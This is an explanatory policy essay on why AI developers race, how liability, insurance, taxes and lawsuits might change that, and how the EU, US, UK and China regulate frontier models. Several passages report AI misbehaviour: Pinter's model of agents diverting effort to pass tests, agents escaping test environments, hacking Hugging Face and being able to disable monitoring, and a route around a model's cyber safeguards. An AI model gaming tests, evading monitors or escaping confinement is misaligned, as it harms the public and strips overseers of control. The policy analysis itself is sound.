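Until governments agree on something like a collective veto, each developer decides for itself how fast to go. Even a developer that shared the public's beliefs and values would have a financial reason to take more risk than the public should want. It keeps much of the profit from going ahead, but it can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $300 billion causes a disaster that ruins it and costs everyone else $10 trillion, its shareholders bear about 3% of the loss.

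The risk of dying in an extinction gives the people who run the company less reason for caution than it might seem. Suppose a selfish executive ignores the other 8 billion lives, owns $1 billion of shares, and values their own life at $500 million, fifty times the usual figure. A 1% risk of death costs this executive $5 million, which a 0.5% rise in the share price would offset.

Smaller harms create the same gap. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes that the harm from misleading sales claims and disinformation written by AI usually falls on the public, while the companies using the AI may face consequences only if a court finds them liable. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace.

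### Three developers who would all rather wait

Competition widens the gap. Suppose three developers, each worth $300 billion, can launch a new model now or spend a year making it safer. They share $90 billion of profit whatever they do, so each earns $30 billion if all wait or all rush. A developer that rushes takes $10 billion from each of its two rivals. It also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three, which costs each of them $3 billion on average.

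| Developers that rush | Each one that rushes expects | Each one that waits expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $30 billion |
| One | $47 billion | $17 billion |
| Two | $34 billion | $4 billion |
| All three | $21 billion | – |

A developer is $17 billion better off rushing, whatever its rivals do. All three therefore rush and expect $21 billion each, although each would have had $30 billion if all had waited. The public does much worse. If the disaster would cost everyone else $10 trillion, a 3% chance of it is an expected loss of $300 billion, while customers gain perhaps $50 billion from having the models a year earlier.

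Merging the three into one company would end the race, because rushing would no longer take profit from rivals, but the merged company would still weigh only its own losses. If it could earn an extra $20 billion by accepting a 1% chance of disaster, it would go ahead, because its own expected loss would be only $9 billion, or 1% of its $900 billion. The expected cost to the public would be $100 billion.

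In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would let everyone slow down together. Bengio and colleagues also note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

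### A gap that remains without a race

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms install too much AI even though they are not racing each other. The firms in the model use AI agents rather than develop them.

Each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest to something the owner doesn't want, such as passing tests without solving the problem behind them. It chooses the split that maximises

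(share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit) + score from diverted capacity

The owner knows the agent's goal but can't control how much capacity the agent diverts. Each extra unit diverted adds less to the score than the one before. Diversion also endangers everyone by raising the chance of a shared disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. That chance is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total capacity diverted and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

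Market prices limit diversion to some extent. When agents divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI then earns more profit, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work. The risk of disaster, however, encourages diversion. A disaster would destroy profits but not the agent's score, so an agent that expects one has little reason to care about profit. With one set of invented numbers, the same economy can settle at about 3% of capacity diverted and a 14% chance of disaster, or at 87% diverted and near-certain disaster, depending on what the agents expect one another to do.

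An owner deciding how much capacity to install leaves out three effects on everyone else:

- *Prices.* The owner assumes that wages will stay the same. When every firm expands, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any owner planned for.
- *Incentives.* The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which weakens every agent's interest in profit and leads to still more diversion.
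- *Direct risk.* Everyone becomes more likely to lose income in a disaster.

In Pinter's numerical example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity. The last bit of that capacity costs 0.200 per unit, measured in welfare, and benefits its owner by the same amount, so no firm wants to install less. Its benefit to society is only 0.141. People would be best off if every firm installed 0.86 units, 14% less.

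The result depends on several assumptions. All three effects disappear if owners can stop diversion altogether, so the model does not cover misuse, where an AI does exactly what a criminal asks. The price effect also disappears if firms commit to hiring workers before the agents divide up their capacity, though the other two remain. The model also assumes that each firm is too small to notice its own effect on the chance of disaster, which poorly describes the handful of companies at the frontier.

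With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose one makes software and the other makes devices that need it. If device makers install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes scarcer and more valuable, and the agents in software firms may return enough capacity to useful work to make everyone better off. Pinter tested 27 versions of a similar example, and in 25 of them a small expansion of one industry raised welfare.

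To estimate the scale, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for plausible inputs. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which gave chances of about 68% and 83%. All these figures are guesses by chatbots that frontier AI companies made. Pinter makes a good case that firms can overinvest in AI even without a race, but nobody yet knows by how much.

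### What a promise to pause is worth

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that sets out their capability thresholds and the safeguards each threshold requires. These frameworks have to deal with the awkward case where a company's safeguards aren't ready but its rivals carry on.

A company can promise to wait regardless of what its rivals do. In the example above, that costs it $17 billion, and its rivals have no reason to follow. It can instead promise to wait only if the others do. If all three developers make that promise and can check on one another, all of them wait and nobody loses. If they can't check, each can gain $17 billion by rushing in secret.

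Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a unilateral commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. The company dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants the leading companies to slow down together instead, because he thinks that building AI too fast is reckless but that not building it would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

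A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues for continuing development on the grounds that if things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and 60% when anyone else does, a careful company that stops doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the two percentages, and a company that wants to continue is in a poor position to estimate them. The argument also assumes that the company's presence doesn't make its rivals go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic does speed up its rivals by drawing them into a race to superintelligence, and he considers the safety standard it sets far too low.

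OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. It is much less reasonable for loss of control, because every additional system is another chance for something to go wrong. In the example, each developer that rushes likewise adds a full percentage point of risk.

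### Anthropic's delay and its critics

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the statement. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitments. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

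Twelve days later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment and other projects. The transfer may matter more than the six weeks, since a delay lowers the risk only if people work on safety during it.

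The delay answers part of the criticism by showing that Anthropic will sometimes slow down while its rivals don't, without an incident to force it. By contrast, Fortune reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment. But Anthropic chose its delay and can end it, whereas the promise it dropped would have bound it even when stopping was expensive.

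Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Evaluators inside the company could check that. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise might have had other causes, but it doesn't suggest that investors thought the delay expensive.

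The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay gains only two or three days, but Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could gain more. Lifland reports that if the company kept to that waiting period throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

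Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, even the 60-day rule he wants governments to impose would provide only about four months. The waiting periods Anthropic follows or proposes are therefore much shorter than his own standard requires, and he relies on coordination between companies and countries to provide the remaining time.

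### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability makes a company count harm to other people by requiring it to pay for that harm afterwards. It works well when victims can show who hurt them and the company can afford the damages. If a medical chatbot's errors cost patients $2 billion and the developer must pay all of it, preventing those errors is worth $2 billion to the developer. If only a quarter of the patients can trace their injury and win in court, preventing the errors is worth only $500 million to it. Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages by four, but they would need to know how many victims never sued.

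Liability adds almost nothing to a developer's incentive to avoid the largest disasters. In the example of the three developers, a court could order a ruined company to pay $10 trillion, but its shareholders would already have lost everything, so the company would make the same choice with or without the threat of a lawsuit. If the disaster caused human extinction, there would be no court to hold the company liable.

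The usual legal standard also leaves some harm uncovered. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety rules shouldn't excuse them. A company that did take reasonable care would owe nothing for the harm it still caused, so it would still have too little reason to ask whether to build the system at all. Amodei concludes that society needs regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees because liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

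*Compulsory insurance* makes the developer pay before a disaster instead of after it. An insurer that covered a developer for $2 trillion would have to charge at least $20 billion more if the developer rushed, since rushing adds a 1% chance of a payout. That exceeds the $17 billion the developer would gain by rushing, so it would wait. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safety work. But rushing would still be profitable if the cover were below $1.7 trillion, which is nearly six times what the developer is worth, and private insurers probably could not promise that much. American nuclear operators must all contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but the law caps what they pay.

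Insurance also fails for extinction risk. An insurer never has to pay for a disaster that kills everyone, so competition would push the price of covering it to zero.

*A tax* avoids that problem because the government sets the rate and collects the money while everyone is alive. In the example, any charge above $17 billion on launching early would make all three developers wait. None would pay the charge, and each would end up richer. A flat tax on all developers would not discourage rushing, because they would owe it whether they rushed or waited. The government therefore has to observe which developers are rushing, and "rushing" is hard to define. Computing capacity is much easier to measure but is only loosely related to danger.

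In Pinter's two-industry example, a small tax on one industry's capacity raises welfare, but the same tax on the other lowers it by holding back the industry whose growth was making agents elsewhere behave better. Taxing both at a tenth of the cost of adding capacity raises welfare slightly, by the equivalent of a 0.047% rise in consumption. Firms in the model do better by moving some of their spending from capacity to checking what their agents do. If they all check more without cutting capacity, they may gain nothing, because the extra useful work pushes up wages and makes useful work less profitable.

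### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can sue an AI developer without waiting for a disaster. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, although Amodei described the economic damage from that attack as minimal. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court and calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or harms the community at large. Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from its risky practices.

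Taking away profits is a promising remedy because the court doesn't need to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. In the example, a developer that rushes earns an extra $20 billion and loses $3 billion on average from the added risk to itself. If the state always took back the $20 billion, nobody would rush. But the state would have to succeed more than 85% of the time to make rushing unprofitable on average. A loss-making company may also have no profits to hand over, even if rushing has raised its value.

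OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. But pointing to other labs is a poor excuse if the danger was known. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

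The suit could discourage developers from looking for problems in their models or describing them precisely. Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Courts and legislators could reduce this danger by treating companies that report promptly more leniently than companies that hide what they know. The case is only weeks old, and a judge probably won't decide for a long time whether a near miss can count as a public nuisance.

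### Agreements to slow down, and the suit against them

The three developers in the example could solve their problem by agreeing to wait, but the agreement would have to include everyone able to race. If two of them wait and the third rushes, the two that wait expect $17 billion each, less than the $21 billion each would expect if all three rushed, so they would soon leave the agreement. Amodei says the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long American companies could wait by themselves before they had the same reason to stop waiting.

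An agreement between competitors may also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The main evidence is that on 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with it.

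The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This weakens their claim that the employees' July statement was an early sign of coordination, because the statement was a request to the government. Executives who publicly endorse the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to do anything, and each would still gain by rushing.

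The plaintiffs' worry is still serious. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money at their customers' expense and claim that the delay is for safety. In the example, an agreement to wait raises the developers' combined profits by $27 billion and costs customers $50 billion. The agreement is worthwhile only because it spares the public an expected loss of $300 billion, which American antitrust law gives judges little room to consider. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected public safety.

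The court has not decided whether the companies' statements amount to an agreement. Until it does, the suit gives them a reason not to even discuss a joint slowdown. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the US government to mediate such talks, or at least to enable them. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safe for companies to share test results and warnings. A binding limit on how fast they improve their models would be much safer legally if a government imposed it, and it would also cover developers that refused to sign a voluntary agreement.

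## How governments weigh the risks and benefits

A government that limits how fast companies improve their models has to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. Governments seldom publish that reasoning, so outsiders have to infer it from the rules. It helps to ask what the government counts as a benefit, what it counts as a harm, who must prove their case, what triggers action, and whether the government makes decisions about energy use through the same process.

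The burden of proof matters a great deal when evidence is thin. Suppose developers build 200 models, ten of them dangerous, and tests correctly classify 30% of each kind but are inconclusive for the rest. If developers can release any model that hasn't been proven dangerous, seven dangerous ones reach the public. Requiring proof of safety before release would stop all ten, but would also hold back 133 safe models. The burden of proof therefore determines what happens to the 140 models with inconclusive results, and only better tests can reduce that number.

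### European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers, the companies that bring a model to market. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold.

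The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights from theft. Providers don't need to get permission to release a model or show that it is beneficial, and large benefits don't exempt them from these duties. The EU is supposed to weigh benefits when it writes a law. But the Commission's formal study of the Act's costs and benefits dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models, so the study didn't cover those rules.

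In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers of measurable ability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must then justify why its chosen limits, with a safety margin, keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. If a model fails the company's own test, the company must reduce the risk before proceeding.

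The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk. One provider could set its limit for the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and both could comply if the EU's AI Office accepted their reasoning. In aviation, the regulator sets that figure. Leaving the choice to a company with billions of dollars at stake is the Code's biggest weakness. But nobody could defend a single figure for AI today, and the AI Office can compare and challenge the limits that providers put in writing. Outsiders are much less able to do so, because providers need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to reduce the risk.

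The main change in 2026 was enforcement. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, order the provider to restrict or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, far less than the $17 billion a developer gained by rushing in the example of three rivals. The power to recall a model is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine. Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out, but the Act and its penalties still apply to the company. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to as late as December 2027, but the proposal kept the safety duties on general-purpose models.

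### Cost–benefit review in the United States

American agencies have a formal procedure for weighing benefits against harms. President Reagan introduced it in 1981, and Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, still governs it. An agency planning a rule with an effect of $100 million or more a year must estimate the costs and benefits, compare alternatives and show that the benefits justify the costs. A White House office reviews the analysis and can send it back.

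An agency that can't estimate the probability of a disaster can still calculate how much a rule would have to reduce it to justify the rule's cost. Suppose a rule on testing AI models costs developers $500 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Officials who put the risk at 1% a year and think testing removes a tenth of it should approve the rule. Those who put the risk at 0.1% and expect the same proportional reduction should reject it. Officials still have to judge which estimate is right, but to use this method they must state their assumptions in public, where others can object.

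The procedure has a bias towards inaction, because an agency must justify a costly rule but can ignore a danger without analysis. President Trump strengthened that bias in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to repeal at least ten old rules to offset the cost of each new one. Agencies must offset a rule's costs regardless of its benefits, so the testing rule would need $500 million of savings elsewhere even if it prevented $10 billion of harm, unless it qualified for a national security exemption.

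For powerful AI, the bigger limit is that the review covers only regulations, meaning agency rules that apply generally. It does not cover presidential orders or instructions to a single company, and the federal government used both for its most important AI decisions in 2026.

### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on powerful models and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

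The order treats innovation and national strength as the benefits and cyberattacks as the harm. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. Electricity comes up only because local utilities are among the organisations that officials should help defend against hackers. The order sets no level of danger at which anyone should delay a model.

Officials had considered going further. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". Trump withdrew an earlier draft of the order hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American firms competing with China. Reviewing models like drugs would also be difficult in practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug if its maker shows that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated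 use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no trial could measure its total benefit. A standard drug review also takes about ten months, and rivals would probably have released something better by then.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter it received on 12 June gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

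Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. If that is right, the withdrawal took a useful product from hundreds of millions of people and prevented little harm, because attackers could use another model. If officials knew of something worse, a short withdrawal may have been well justified. The government published no reasoning, so outsiders can't tell which was the case. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable after the government relaxed the controls at the end of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

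The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter covered every foreign national, but the rule the department cited covers only military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China.

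It is also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. Showing source code to a foreigner can count as one, even inside the United States. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its code or weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rule on showing technology to foreigners in the United States also exempts finished software, even though people can reverse-engineer it. That would weaken the case if officials argued that foreign rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's position.

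### Whether this amounts to licensing

Two weeks after the letter, the government had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and the company told officials who those partners were. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as saying such a process should not become "the long-term default". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration had begun deciding which companies get early access, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

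Critics on the left and the right call this licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same argument from the right.

The administration can point out that the order rules out being read as authority for compulsory licensing. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post saying that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Just Security adds that a compulsory permit without backing from Congress would soon fail in court.

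The two sides partly mean different things by "licence". No statute makes it illegal to release a powerful model without permission, so there is no legal licence. But after June, no developer could rule out a ban if it refused an official request to delay a release. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million a day from a new model, and officials ask it to wait two weeks. Waiting would cost $700 million. If refusing brought even a one-in-four chance of a 60-day ban, it would cost $750 million on average, so the company would wait.

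The arrangement therefore has the main drawback of licensing, waiting for officials to agree, but lacks the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that normally come with a licence. The government finished the voluntary framework in August, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments aren't independent of each other.

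Secrecy can also distort competition. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely excluded from the preview. The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could secretly give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company he disliked. It notes that the Pentagon had already been fighting Anthropic in court for months.

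Just Security criticises the administration for not making the review binding, but credits the order with building a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in hacking. A better system would also need such a benchmark. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that other models, including some whose weights anyone can download, may soon have the same abilities. Early access is therefore useful mainly because it gives defenders time to repair their software, and the 30 days will help only if they use them to do so.

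Congress could supply the missing rules. Anthropic objected to the June letter but supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create that power, give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), and override state AI laws.

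### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the EU's computing threshold but below California's. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The two cutoffs are fairly consistent, since 50 deaths valued at $10 million each come to $500 million, which is half the damage cutoff. Both are far lower than the million deaths or $100 billion that counted as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.

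The definition doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe may be. Companies must publish how they assess and limit the danger, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but this law doesn't let it block a release, so a company that truthfully publishes a weak safety plan may be obeying the law.

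New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the ban. The ban would have required a court or an official to decide how much risk was reasonable, a judgement that neither state now makes.

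Disclosure laws cost companies little and let states enforce promises that companies had already made. But they don't limit how dangerous a model can be, and developers complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports on a bipartisan House proposal that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. A single national standard would save companies some paperwork, but if Congress removed the state duties without creating similar federal ones, it would remove some of the few binding safety rules that American developers face.

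### United Kingdom

Britain relies on testing more than on rules. The government's AI Security Institute evaluates models that companies choose to share, often before release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop one, so its findings don't automatically lead to action.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which the Institute's directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

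The next day Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that he wants to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
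- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham lists better healthcare, good jobs and growth as benefits of AI, and says that humans must always keep control of it. If developers had to demonstrate that control before building a more capable system, the Institute's letter implies that none of them could go ahead. Burnham hasn't proposed such a test, and without one his principle leaves companies free to keep building more capable systems while researchers are still working out how to control them.

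Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. This order is defensible because American companies own most of the leading models, and a British law alone might only keep those models out of Britain. The government also has skilled testers who give it evidence that few others have. But the testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine, and the government won't introduce a law that could change this until other countries agree.

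Britain is more willing to regulate data centres than AI models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the country's security rules to data centres and require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours. No British law requires a developer to report that a model has escaped from a test environment.

### China

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. A company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce.

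A technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit is unusual because it counts needless refusal, a lost benefit, as a failure. The tests mostly cover harms from content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon.

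China addresses catastrophic AI risk mainly through non-binding guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control. The government also treats the spread of AI through industry and public services as a benefit in itself. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, announced in August 2025, aims for agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

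This system puts the burden of proof on the company and gives it known pass marks, which American developers have lacked since June. Officials can act before a harmful service spreads. But the government also uses this power to censor, and officials who must meet an adoption target have a reason to approve services. The registration requirement is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because it doesn't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. AI agents have already escaped from developers' internal environments elsewhere.

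### Why international agreements are weak

The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* of 9 November 2026 shows how little governments and companies have agreed on. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

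Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN agreement would include countries that face the risks but have no leading developers of their own. It would also need support from the United States and China, whose companies build most of the frontier models.

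In September 2026, G20 ministers took a quite different approach from Burnham's compact when they adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which promote research, private investment and commercial use. In an accompanying statement, the ministers call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". MeriTalk, an American outlet on government technology, reports that the principles favour existing rules for each sector over new requirements for AI. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that all 20 countries agreed. Burnham therefore has to persuade the same group to accept common safeguards about a year after it endorsed letting each country set its own policies.

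Governments that weigh the risks differently can easily fail to agree, even if they are all honest and would keep their word. Suppose a joint slowdown would cost each of two countries $200 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost each $30 trillion. The first government thinks the slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $300 billion to it. The second thinks the cut would be a tenth as large, worth $30 billion. By their own estimates, the first country would gain $100 billion and the second would lose $170 billion, so the first would have to pay the second more than its own gain to get it to join.

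Suppose instead that the two governments consider sharing incident reports, which would cost each $1 billion. If the worried government values the reduction in risk at $15 billion and the other values it at $1.5 billion, both sign. Agreements that need everyone's consent tend to include only what the least worried member will accept, and the *Paris Call* appears to be an example. Such agreements are still useful, because shared incident reports could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together and make a stronger agreement possible later.

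The governments also disagree about what to prevent. The EU includes damage to fundamental rights among the harms, the American order concentrates on hacking, and China's pass marks mostly concern content that the state considers harmful. A treaty against "harmful AI" would therefore mean something different in each place. Loss of control is a more promising subject for a treaty, because no government would benefit from a system that nobody could control. But each may fear that its rivals will keep developing such systems in secret.

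### Who decides about energy

Hardly any of these processes weigh a model's electricity use against its benefits or dangers. The EU comes closest, since the AI Act makes providers record each model's energy consumption, but separate energy laws cover the efficiency of data centres. In the United States, state utility commissions approve electricity rates, a federal commission oversees interstate transmission, and local councils decide what companies may build. In Britain, the energy regulator and grid operator handle grid connections. A council of ministers and companies discusses how to power AI, but it has no role in deciding whether a model is safe. China's planning agency coordinates AI Plus and sets efficiency targets for data centres, so it can consider AI adoption and electricity use together, but the internet regulator handles safety.

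Energy experts and AI governance experts are also separate groups. An attendee writing in Resources reported that people at CERAWeek, the energy industry's largest annual gathering, discussed how to power data centres and how AI might make new energy supplies available, but said little about how to govern the technology.

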